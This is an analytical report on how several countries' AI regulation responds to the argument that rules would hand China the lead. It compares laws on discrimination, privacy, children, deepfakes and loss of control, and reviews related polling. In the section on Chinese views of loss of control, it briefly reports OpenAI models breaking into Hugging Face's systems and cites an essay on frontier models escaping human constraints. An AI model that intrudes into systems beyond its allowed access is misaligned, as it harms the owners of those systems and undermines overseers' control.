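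Reynolds's argument resembles the race argument, but while an American senator fears that a compulsory test would let China catch up, Reynolds fears that it would lead American companies to keep their best models out of Britain. This puts safety tests at greater risk than bias audits, because OpenAI has little reason to leave Britain over audits of a supermarket's hiring software. That is nearly the opposite of what the selectivity claim predicts.

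The fear has some basis, because Britain is a much smaller market than the EU and a company would lose less by staying away. Constantin also cites a Guardian report that officials worry the institute could lose its early access to American tools because of a new regulator. If that happened, a law meant to improve safety could leave the government knowing less about new models.

But developers already submit models to the institute voluntarily, so requiring them to continue would add little work. They would probably dislike a power to act on bad results, but without that power a failed test might change nothing. The EU has imposed binding duties on the same developers since August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not left the EU market. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, says correctly that Parliament still has the legal power to set the terms for AI sold in Britain, but Reynolds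 worries that some developers might no longer want to sell there.

### British rules on sexual images, children and automated decisions

Britain has moved faster on sexual deepfakes. Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already a crime, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create one without consent or ask someone else to. The government brought the new offences into force in February 2026, after the scandal over Grok.

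The same act weakened a protection against automated decisions. Previously, a company could leave an important decision entirely to software only in a few circumstances, such as when the person had explicitly consented. It can now do so much more freely, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The company must tell people about the decision, let them contest it and give them a way to reach a human. A job applicant rejected by software can therefore still challenge the result, but usually can't object to the use of software in the first place. Ministers promoted the act as a help to growth, which was not a reason they had for the deepfake offence.

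Britain has protected children mostly through the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to shield them from pornography and from content that encourages suicide. The act didn't clearly cover chatbots that talk to one person at a time and don't search the web. In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbots under the act's duties on illegal content. It had already announced plans to outlaw nudification apps and the possession of AI tools designed to make child abuse images. The plan to ban possession of those tools dates from the month the institute was renamed, when ministers were also ending a research interest in another AI harm.

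### Canada's act dies with the parliamentary session

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022. It would have made companies assess "high-impact" systems and reduce the risk of harm or "biased output", a term tied to the grounds of discrimination in Canadian human rights law. The government later proposed amendments that added duties for general-purpose models, so the act would have covered both algorithmic discrimination and some of the risks from powerful models.

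Canada's AI act never reached a final vote, because of a political crisis rather than any argument about China. On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and suspended Parliament, which killed every unfinished government bill, including the privacy reform in the same package and a separate Online Harms Act that would have protected children on social media. The AI act was already in difficulty after two and a half years. Critics complained that it left its most important definitions to later regulations, and that the department responsible for promoting the industry would also police it.

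Competition does more to explain why the act hasn't come back. The new prime minister, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. In June 2025 Solomon said the country would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and concentrate on the economic benefits. He added that international limits were hard to achieve because the United States and China "have no desire to buy into any constraint or regulation". Solomon was arguing that a middle-sized country gains little from restraint when the two largest powers refuse it. This is close to the race argument, though he wasn't promising that Canada would win.

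That point is fairly strong for loss of control over AI, since a Canadian rule can't stop a dangerous system built in California or Shanghai. It is weak for AI used in hiring and lending, because Canada can protect its own residents there whatever China does. Solomon seems to have accepted part of this, because he said his regulatory work would focus on privacy and data protection. He chose this focus even though the race argument threatens privacy rules more than most.

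The United States has directly influenced Canadian technology policy. Trump broke off trade talks in June 2025 over a digital services tax that fell largely on American companies, and Carney's government cancelled the tax within days. The tax wasn't an AI rule, but a minister planning one would have seen that it could draw similar pressure.

The government's proposals in 2025 were narrower than the lost act. In June it introduced Bill C-8, on the cyber security of essential services such as energy, banking and telecommunications. In December it introduced Bill C-16, which would extend the crime of sharing intimate images without consent to sexual deepfakes. For generative AI in general, Canada had a voluntary code for companies, dating from 2023.

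### Australia drops its mandatory guardrails

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. Companies would have had to test their systems, keep records, allow for human control, tell people when AI made decisions about them, and give those people a way to challenge the result. A voluntary standard with nearly the same content came out at the same time.

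Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 left out the mandatory guardrails. The government chose instead to rely on existing laws, most of which apply whatever technology a company uses, and to fill gaps as they appear. Its reasons were economic, especially the hope of attracting investment in data centres, and had little to do with beating a rival. In August the Productivity Commission, an official advisory body, had estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. It advised the government to pause the guardrails until it had checked where existing law fell short.

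Opponents of American AI laws use the same defence, but it is weak for discrimination because rejected applicants often lack evidence. The guardrails on disclosure and record-keeping would have provided some of that evidence. They would also have applied to developers of general-purpose models. For these models, the plan instead funded an AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million, which can test models and give advice but can't order companies to do anything.

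Promises of investment did not always persuade the Australian government. In October 2025 it refused to create a copyright exception for AI training, although technology companies had argued that an exception would bring money into the country.

Australia has been among the strictest democracies on online safety. Industry codes that the regulator, eSafety, registered in September 2025 require companion chatbots to keep children out of sexual conversations and away from material that encourages self-harm. The codes took effect in March 2026, and a company that ignores an order to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. A 2024 law made sharing sexual deepfakes of adults without consent punishable by up to six years in prison. The government has also promised to ban nudification apps. eSafety has already used existing standards against a British-based company whose nudification services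 drew about 100,000 Australian visitors a month, and the company withdrew them from Australia in November 2025.

Australia's online safety rules are a good test of how much the alliance with Washington matters, because most of the large platforms they bind are American. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. If fear of Washington had decided which rules Australia kept, it should have dropped the online safety rules first. Instead it kept them and dropped the guardrails, which covered Australian banks and employers as well as foreign developers. Pressure from Australian businesses explains this choice better than fear of Washington does.

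Australia has also added consumer protections outside AI policy. A privacy law passed in 2024 requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies, from 10 December 2026, that they use software for important decisions. A 2025 law on scams lets the government impose duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms. Neither law helps a rejected applicant as much as the guardrails would have, but together they are strong evidence that Australia did not give up on protecting consumers.

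### The fate of each harm in the three countries

Proposals for general AI laws failed in Canada and Australia, and Britain never produced one, but narrow rules on sexual images advanced in all three countries. Rules on children's safety also advanced in Britain and Australia, but not in Canada, where the Online Harms Act died on the same day as the AI act. "Lapsed" below means that a bill died when a session of Parliament ended, without a decision on its merits.

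| Harm | Britain | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Equality law kept as binding; research on bias dropped | AI act lapsed | Mandatory guardrails dropped; similar guidance voluntary |
| Privacy | Limits on automated decisions weakened | Reform lapsed; older law kept as binding | Disclosure duty newly added |
| Harm to children | Online Safety Act kept as binding; wider cover for chatbots promised | Online Harms Act lapsed | Chatbot codes newly added |
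| Sexual deepfakes | Crime of creating them newly added | Crime of sharing them proposed | Crime of sharing them newly added |
| Fraud | General law kept as binding | General law kept as binding | Scams law newly added |
| False or political content | No new AI rule | No new AI rule | Misinformation bill dropped in 2024 |
| Weapons and cyber misuse | Model tests voluntary; cyber bill before Parliament | AI act lapsed; cyber bill proposed | Mandatory guardrails dropped |
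| Loss of control | Model tests voluntary; new powers proposed | AI act lapsed | Mandatory guardrails dropped |

Australia's misinformation bill failed mainly because opponents feared censorship, so it belongs in the table but isn't evidence about the effect of competition. The repeated entries for the Canadian act and the Australian guardrails matter more, because each was a single measure that covered both discrimination and powerful models, and no part of either survived. If they were coded only under discrimination, both countries would seem to support the selectivity claim, even though they gave up binding duties on frontier developers at the same time.

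## How do China, Japan and South Korea combine promotion with rules?

American politicians cite China as a rival when they oppose AI rules, but China regulates chatbots for children and labels on generated content more strictly than the US federal government does. South Korea has a general AI law that covers both hiring software and very large models, though it has suspended the fines. Japan's law to promote AI contains no penalties. All three governments want their AI industries to compete with foreign ones, so their laws help show how much consumer protection a country can keep while competing.

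### How China's 2023 rules changed before they took effect

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, drafted rules on generative AI in April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT came out. The draft, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), would in effect have created a general licence, because companies would have had to submit a security assessment to the CAC before offering any generative AI service to the public. The final rules, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect that August and require an assessment only from services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people.

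| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | Before any public service | Only for services that could sway opinion |
| Political content | Must reflect "Socialist Core Values" | Much the same |
| Accuracy | Output must be "true and accurate" | Companies must take steps to increase accuracy |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months | Retrain or otherwise correct it, with no deadline |
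| Privacy | No profiling of users from what they type | Ban on profiling removed |
| Overuse | Protect all users from addiction | Protect minors |
| Discrimination | Prevent it on eight grounds, such as sex and age | Prevent it on nine, with health added |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan | No fines of their own, but other laws may supply them |

The narrower assessment helps specialised products most, because a program that drafts invoices, for example, is unlikely to sway public opinion. A general chatbot with millions of users clearly could, so the companies with the most advanced AI still have to be assessed.

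The final rules also exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. An employer could therefore use a model internally to rank job applicants without being subject to the duty to prevent discrimination. Applicants have some protection under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects them, and refuse one that software made alone.

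*Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) attributes the changes to feedback from companies, academics and others during the consultation. It also cites the legal scholar Wang Liming, who thought China's greatest danger was falling behind technologically. Another Chinese scholar wrote that "the failure to develop AI is the biggest threat to our national security". These are Chinese versions of the race argument, and they circulated while regulators were loosening the rules.

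The regulators loosened the rules selectively, but the pattern doesn't match the selectivity claim. They weakened the rules on licensing, accuracy and privacy the most. They kept the duty to prevent discrimination, the kind of rule American officials have attacked most, and added another ground of discrimination to it, but they removed a separate ban on discriminatory output. They left the controls on political speech almost unchanged.

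### Is China's leniency a strategy?

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that foreigners misread the 2023 rules as a restraint on the industry. In her view, the rules offer "little protective value to the Chinese public" and serve mainly to announce that the government wants AI to grow.

She argues that Chinese regulators and courts have wide discretion, so they look to new rules for signs of what the leadership wants. Seven agencies, including the economic planning agency, signed the 2023 rules, which call for "tolerant and cautious" management. Judges and local officials would have read this as advice to be lenient with AI companies. Investors also needed reassurance, because a crackdown on technology firms between 2020 and 2022 had cut the firms' market value by more than $1 trillion.

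Zhang also thinks the government has little reason to be strict. It invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. American chip controls have made it more eager to support them. Discrimination, lost privacy and misinformation harm people, but she argues that they had not yet seriously threatened political stability. Leniency could give China a short-term advantage over Europe, which has heavier rules, and the United States, where AI companies face many private lawsuits.

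The way officials applied the rules supports Zhang's view. The CAC approved 11 companies' services two weeks after the rules took effect, and more than 40 models had approval by January 2024. Lawyers told Zhang that many companies now only had to register their assessments with a local office. But Baidu's founder counted 238 Chinese models at that time, so most had no approval for public release. Zhang treats the unapproved models as a gap in oversight, because models for internal or business use didn't need approval. The figures could also mean that the approval process was still holding some companies back.

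Some of Zhang's evidence is now out of date. She wrote that nobody had yet used these rules to hold a Chinese AI company responsible for an infringement. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found an AI service liable for producing images of the Japanese character Ultraman, relying partly on the 2023 rules. The case shows that the rules can support a claim, but the court awarded only 10,000 yuan, so it is weak evidence that they are harsh. Zhang also expected the EU to enforce its AI Act rigorously, but the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027.

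A different explanation is that Chinese policy moves in cycles. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that the government's balance between growth and control shifts with its view of the country's technology and economy. A summary by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which published the paper, divides the years since 2017 into four periods:

- light regulation and heavy investment until early 2020
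- a crackdown until late 2022
- a looser period of catching up until early 2025
- a "Crossroads Era" that began with DeepSeek's breakthrough

Zhang was writing during the third period, when Chinese AI companies were behind and the economy was weak. If Singer and Sheehan are right, the leniency she describes was a response to those conditions, and officials could withdraw it once they felt more secure. The rules of 2025 and 2026 fit this explanation better than the idea that leniency was a lasting strategy.

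### Labels, delivery workers and prices

China had binding rules on algorithms before it had any on chatbots. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) traces the first binding rules, which covered recommendation algorithms, to the Communist Party's alarm in 2017 over ByteDance's news apps. The apps chose stories for each reader automatically, which weakened the party's control over public debate.

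By the time regulators finished the rules in December 2021, they had added protections that had little to do with news. Journalists and academics had documented how delivery apps set dangerous schedules for couriers, so the rules protect workers managed by algorithms. They also forbid excessive price discrimination and let users turn off recommendations. Rules on synthetic media, which followed in 2022, require labels on content that might mislead people and make platforms prompt users to get consent before editing someone else's face or voice.

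Since September 2025, further rules have required two kinds of label on AI-generated content, one that users can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata that software can read. Platforms must check for the hidden label and mark content that appears to be synthetic. The labels can warn the target of a scam, but officials can also use the hidden ones to trace a satirical video to the service that produced it.

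### Rules for companion chatbots

China's rules on companion chatbots took effect on 15 July 2026. Roeingh (2026), in *Love, Simulated*, calls them the world's first national rules specifically for such services. They ban companies from offering minors a virtual partner or any similar close relationship. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other companion services, and parents must be able to block characters and limit spending.

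Some duties protect adults too. Companies may not flatter users so much that those users become dependent, or make it hard to leave a conversation. They must send a reminder to anyone who has chatted for two hours without a break, and alert a guardian or emergency contact if a user is in immediate danger of suicide. A service needs a security assessment when it launches and again when it reaches a million registered users.

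*China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, connects the rules to a survey of more than 8,500 minors. More than a fifth of them wanted AI as their only conversation partner.

The large companies responded quickly. Ten days before the rules took effect, *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were about to disable customised characters. Tencent had closed its companion service in June. Doubao has roughly 345 million monthly users. Some people lost characters they had talked to for years, including imitations of dead relatives.

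These closures are good evidence that Chinese consumer rules affect what companies do. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about €26,000), even when someone has been hurt, so fear of fines can't explain the closures. The regulators' power to suspend a service was a much greater threat. Officials were also willing to restrain a market worth about 50 billion yuan a year, which analysts expected to more than double by 2027.

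The protection has gaps. ByteDance let Doubao's users move their data to its sister app, Maoxiang, so some relationships may continue there. Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that it "may" check a user's age, and children can borrow an adult's identity number. According to Roeingh, observers have also linked the rules to China's falling birth rate, because officials worry that young people will choose virtual partners over real ones. The ban benefits teenagers whatever its motive, but a government worried about births might also discourage companions that lonely adults find helpful.

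### Loss of control

China has no general AI law. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official of the economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on one, with safety standards that apply throughout an AI system's life (财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Caixin). Wang also promised laws on the supply of data, computing power and algorithms, so the programme is partly industrial policy. The State Council had put an AI law on its legislative plan in June 2023, but Wang's reported remarks gave no date for finishing it.

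Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an unusually stark warning under the name Qing Yuan. 青原 (2026) writes in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop unintended goals and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan calls for safety limits that nobody may cross, but also asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment.

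jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. He adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. This caution is sensible, because an essay places no duty on a developer.

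The warning did have precedents. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described Chinese policymakers as already preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers had raised. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that Beijing's latest safety framework warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI. But such frameworks are guidance. The AI article added to the Cybersecurity Law in January 2026 supports research and calls for better risk monitoring, but it gives developers no specific duty to prevent loss of control.

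Chinese commentators also use the rivalry to defend regulation. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; 钟言, 2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, argues that Europe's strict rules discourage innovation while America pays too little attention to safety. It presents the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems as proof of the American mistake. A Chinese official who accepts this reasoning can support a safety rule as a way to do better than the United States.

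### How far does political control explain the Chinese rules?

Political control explains China's rules on generated content well. A service needs a security assessment if it could sway public opinion, but being able to help someone make a pathogen doesn't trigger one. Zhang found that even a draft technical standard on model safety dealt mainly with content. Political control also explains the exemption for internal use, because a model that only a company's staff can see doesn't threaten the party's hold on public debate.

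China also accepts limits on its models to maintain this control. Developers have to train or filter a chatbot so that it avoids forbidden subjects, and the Jamestown Foundation notes that the controls can remain after a foreign developer adapts a Chinese model. The companies competing at the frontier have to do this extra work. If Chinese leaders thought they could not accept any delay, they would have dropped the political controls along with the general licence.

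Control is a weaker explanation for the rules on couriers' schedules, unfair prices and two-hour chat sessions. A definition of social stability broad enough to cover these problems would cover almost any harm. Regulators probably began by controlling information and then responded to public complaints that didn't challenge the party.

Outsiders have trouble judging Chinese public opinion on AI, because much of the debate is hidden. In a KPMG survey, 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, warns against reading such figures as consent. When the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised state surveillance, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. People may complain about scams and lost jobs, but China has no independent network of privacy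 groups, unions and lawyers that could turn complaints into a campaign.

The lack of visible opposition to a rule, or to its removal, is poor evidence of what Chinese people want. Researchers can compare the two versions of the 2023 rules line by line, but they can't see most of the bargaining in between. Scholars' published opinions show arguments that the authorities tolerated, but officials may have acted on others.

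### Japan promotes AI without penalties

Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion act on 28 May 2025. The act describes AI as important to national security, and one of its basic principles is to improve the "international competitiveness" of Japan's AI industry. It created a headquarters led by the prime minister to write a national plan. The plan followed in December, with the goal of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

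Japan's AI act recognises that careless or malicious use of AI could lead to crime, leaks of personal information and breaches of copyright. The government must investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and may give companies guidance and advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the act sets no penalty for refusing. In January 2026, after the Grok scandal, Japan's Cabinet Office asked the chatbot's operator, X, to improve its safeguards, but could not have fined X under the act for declining.

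Japan otherwise relies on existing law. An employer that discriminates by sex breaks employment law whether or not it uses software, though a rejected applicant there, as elsewhere, may never learn that software was involved. Privacy, fraud and obscenity laws also apply to AI. Official guidelines on fairness and safety are voluntary for companies.

Japan introduced binding consumer protection and security rules in spring 2025 but did not impose any on AI developers in either area. Since April 2025, large platforms have had to respond promptly when someone asks them to remove a defamatory post, which can help victims of deepfakes. Twelve days before it passed the AI act, parliament also approved a cyber defence law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks.

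Japan has no lead in frontier models to protect, and its ministers mostly worry that companies and the public have been slow to adopt AI. That worry is a reason to avoid discouraging small businesses from using it, but it has little bearing on whether to require safety tests for the largest models, since few Japanese companies would have to take them.

### South Korea has duties but no fines yet

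Canada's AI bill failed because of a political crisis, but South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act during one, on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching the president. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its stated aims, set out in the opening article, include protecting people's rights and dignity and working to "strengthen national competitiveness". President Lee Jae-myung, elected in 2025, wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

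The act has three main groups of duties.

- Companies must tell people when a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and must label generated content, with clear notices on realistic deepfakes.
- High-impact AI covers uses that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights, such as medical devices, energy supply, hiring and loans. Companies must manage the risks, provide for human oversight, keep records and explain results as far as is technically possible.
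- Developers of very large models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and set up a system to respond to accidents. The threshold is 10^26 computing operations in training, ten times the EU's default figure. When the act began, officials said that no Korean model had reached it.

The government can fine a company up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a required local representative or disobeying an order to correct a violation. It has suspended these fines until at least January 2027. In the meantime, it plans to investigate only serious cases, such as those in which someone has died.

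Start-ups had pressed for more time. In a survey by the Korean group Startup Alliance shortly before the act took effect, only 2 percent of 101 AI start-ups said they had a proper plan to comply. They complained partly about competition, but also about vague definitions, which would be a problem even in a country with no rivals.

The protection against discrimination is narrower than the list of high-impact uses suggests. To decide whether a use is high-impact, officials consider whether a person takes part in the final decision. They said at the launch that only highly autonomous vehicles clearly qualified so far. An employer could probably avoid the duties by having a manager approve a program's ranking of applicants. Korean civil society groups also say that the act treats the employer or hospital that buys an AI system as the "user" and gives few rights to the applicant or patient.

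Other Korean laws are stricter. Since 2024, people have been able to refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects them, or demand an explanation. Parliament also made it a crime in 2024 even to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, with up to three years in prison, after a scandal over fake nudes shared on the messaging app Telegram. Since January 2024, election law has banned campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote.

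### The fate of each harm in the three countries

| Harm | China | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duty for public AI services kept as binding | Employment law kept as binding; AI guidance voluntary | High-impact duties newly added; fines postponed |
| Privacy | Data law kept as binding; draft ban on profiling dropped | Data law kept as binding | Data law kept as binding |
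| Harm to children | Companion chatbot rules newly added | General law kept as binding | General law kept as binding |
| Sexual deepfakes | Bans on obscene content kept as binding | Obscenity law kept as binding | Crime of possessing them newly added |
| Fraud | General law kept as binding | General law kept as binding | General law kept as binding |
| False or political content | Speech controls kept as binding; wider labels newly added | Platform duty on defamation newly added | Labels newly added; fines postponed |
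| Weapons and cyber misuse | Cybersecurity law kept as binding; AI framework voluntary | Cyber defence law newly added; model tests voluntary | Duties for very large models newly added; fines postponed |
| Loss of control | Framework voluntary; general law planned | Model tests voluntary | Duties for very large models newly added; fines postponed |

None of the three countries protects people from catastrophic misuse but not from discrimination. South Korea added duties covering both harms but suspended the fines for breaching them. Japan left both to guidance and older laws. China's AI rules are firmer on discrimination than on loss of control, although they mostly cover companies that serve the public.

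### Can a country in a race afford consumer rules?

Chinese companies have to label content, keep children away from virtual partners and pass a security assessment before launching a large chatbot. The race argument depends on the rival being free of such burdens, as Abiri's critique of it points out. Chinese companies still trail American developers by only about seven months on average, and the best of them have kept improving as the rules have grown stricter, so a country can evidently impose some consumer rules and remain competitive.

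China's rules may still have held its models back, since nobody can observe how good the models would be without them. Comparing the three countries can't isolate the effect of regulation either, because they differ in other ways. Japan has lighter rules than China and weaker frontier models, but China also has far more AI engineers and a much larger home market.

The Chinese rules do little to slow AI development, partly because most of them apply when a company offers a service to the public, and research is exempt. ByteDance can remove a virtual girlfriend from Doubao without delaying the training of its next model. An American law restricting companions for children would also do little to slow development, so opponents can't reasonably argue that it would give the lead to China, which already has such a rule. The Chinese example gives much less support to a long safety review before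 release, because Chinese regulators abandoned the general version of that idea within three months.

Defenders of the race argument can still point to differences in enforcement. A Chinese official can quietly ease a requirement for a company the government favours, as the CAC seems to have done with licensing. An American company may face state prosecutors and thousands of private claimants, litigation that Zhang counts as a disadvantage for American firms. The same rule could therefore cost a company more in California than in Beijing. This is a good reason to write American rules precisely and to think carefully about who may sue, but it doesn't justify giving American children less protection from companion chatbots than Chinese children have.

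## Does hearing about the race change what people want regulated?

Hearing about a foreign rival can make people more willing to give up a protection, but most American voters still choose AI rules when asked to choose between rules and a lead over China. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the race argument lowers support for a particular AI rule. In the closest experiment, which was about antitrust law, a single sentence about foreign competitors cut support for stronger laws by about ten percentage points.

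### What experiments have found

Researchers can isolate the effect of the race argument by running an experiment in which they show the argument to a random part of the sample and compare that group's answers with everyone else's. In an ordinary poll, people who worry about China may have disliked regulation already.

Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025), in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, reminded some Chinese internet users of the competition with the United States in AI, and others of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies, especially men and people with a college education. Participants also became more likely to see data as a key input for Chinese companies competing in AI. The researchers think nationalism probably explains the effect.

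The abstract gives the direction of the effect but not its size. *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception* (Larsen, 2021), the experiment's registration, describes a plan to survey 2,400 respondents in groups of about 250 to 300 in the middle of 2021. ChatGPT had not yet been released, and opinions may have changed since. Being willing to share data is also different from wanting weaker privacy law, since someone may let an app see her location and still want a law that stops the company from selling it. Wang's warning about reading Chinese surveys as consent also applies here, because patriotic answers are safe to give.

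Brutger and Pond, in *International economic relations and American support for antitrust policy*, tested a message much closer to what American lobbyists say. In the summer of 2020 they surveyed 2,843 Americans about antitrust law, which limits monopolies and large mergers. Some participants read that critics say these laws limit the size of American companies and put them at a disadvantage against foreign ones. Of the participants who read this, 48.5 percent wanted to strengthen the laws, compared with 58.7 percent of those who didn't. A message that antitrust law makes the economy more efficient had no effect.

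This is the best evidence that the race argument could work on voters. But participants read the claim without a rebuttal, which rarely happens in public debate. Antitrust is also an easier target for the argument than a chatbot rule for children, because antitrust law restrains large companies directly. Brutger and Pond expected the warning to affect nationalistic participants more than others, but it didn't.

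An older experiment found a smaller effect. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, gave some Americans a short news article in which a national security official urged heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China. It barely changed their views on military AI or on cooperation with China. A different article, which quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. However, everyone in the study, including the comparison group, had first read that an AI arms race was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe therefore measured the effect of an extra argument on people who had already read about the race, and they didn't ask about consumer protection.

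Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested messages about AI and the economy on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement by an invented politician, who said AI would raise productivity and create jobs and promised to keep the country at the cutting edge. Reading it reduced the share who wanted any policy intervention by 2.6 percentage points, from about 64 percent. A pessimistic statement raised the share by 6.7 points, and one that mentioned both gains and losses raised it by 4. None of the statements was about beating a rival, but the results suggest that a promise of prosperity persuades few people and may fail altogether once someone mentions the risks.

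Researchers could test the selectivity claim on voters by telling half of a sample that new rules would help China, then asking everyone whether they support a bias audit for hiring software, a chatbot rule for children and a safety test for frontier models. The claim predicts that the warning would reduce support for the audit much more than for the safety test.

### Why voters want both a lead and rules

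Americans care about leading in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 adults rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10 in the spring of 2025. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent of 3,488 adults called it extremely or very important in June 2026, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. The two surveys used different scales, so the lower figure in 2026 doesn't show that interest has fallen. Pew also found that 36 percent think China is ahead and 12 percent think the United States is, although American models have led on broad tests since 2023.

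RAND and Pew didn't ask what people would give up for that leadership, but other pollsters made respondents choose. In 2024, TIME published one such poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for caution. The institute ran another in June 2026, and its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey by Change Research, the polling firm where Swartz works. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll that a Democratic and a Republican firm ran together.

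| Poll | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | A "careful controlled approach", or being first to extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose care |
| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if China may take the lead, or not | A majority chose rules |
| Balara, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Protecting the public, or promoting innovation | 80% to 19% |
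| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | More safety review, or helping American companies develop AI quickly | 69% to 19% |

The Change Research question is the closest to the race argument because it includes the possibility that regulation would let China lead. Swartz gives no percentages, so the majority could be narrow. Republicans were less supportive of regulation than Democrats, but more of them wanted it than opposed it, even with that risk. The Fox News question, as Balara describes it, mentions no rival.

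The AI Policy Institute's wording favours caution. In 2024 it defined the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so both options offered protection from rivals. In 2026 the safety option listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, while the other option offered only fast development. Few people would choose speed over preventing a nuclear attack, so the result is weak evidence of whether they would choose speed over a privacy law.

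A survey for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants limits on AI, is even weaker evidence. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026, Semafor) reports that more respondents supported guardrails and copyright than believed America must lead China in technology. But respondents could hold both views, so the comparison doesn't show which one they would give up.

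Many people want both a strategic advantage in AI and more safety review. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, 71 percent put keeping AI from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage ahead of developers' freedom to innovate, and 69 percent preferred more safety review, so at least 40 percent must have chosen both. These respondents may doubt that rules slow developers enough to matter. They may also see rivalry as a reason for control, as with export controls on AI, which 64 percent supported and 16 percent opposed.

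Some people resolve the conflict by wanting rules that bind China too. In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they listen to it. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if America regulated itself. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. The groups were small, and the project aimed to find persuasive messages in favor of regulation, so the tests can show how people reason but not how many agree.

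The result of a forced-choice question depends heavily on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 63 percent chose a temporary ban on building more powerful AI when the only alternative was no regulation, but 21 percent chose the same ban when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. A pollster who offers only "rules" or "beat China" could therefore get a large majority for rules even if many of those voters would prefer something milder.

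Mentioning China in the question may reduce support somewhat. The institute asked about shared international safety standards and included the objection that China would continue "developing AI without restrictions". Fifty-five percent supported the standards and 26 percent opposed them. When the institute asked about a formal safety review and gave red tape as the objection, 65 percent were in favor. But the two questions differ in other ways, and some people may have opposed shared standards because they dislike giving foreign governments influence over American companies.

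### Do people worry about some harms more than others?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) comes closest to distinguishing between the harms. In two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each, the center asked what effect AI would have over the next ten years.

| Area | Expect a negative effect | Expect a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data security | 69% | 6% |
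| Children's safety online | 61% | 11% |
| Jobs | 58% | 12% |
| Accuracy of online news | 51% | 12% |
| Competition with China | 43% | 5% |

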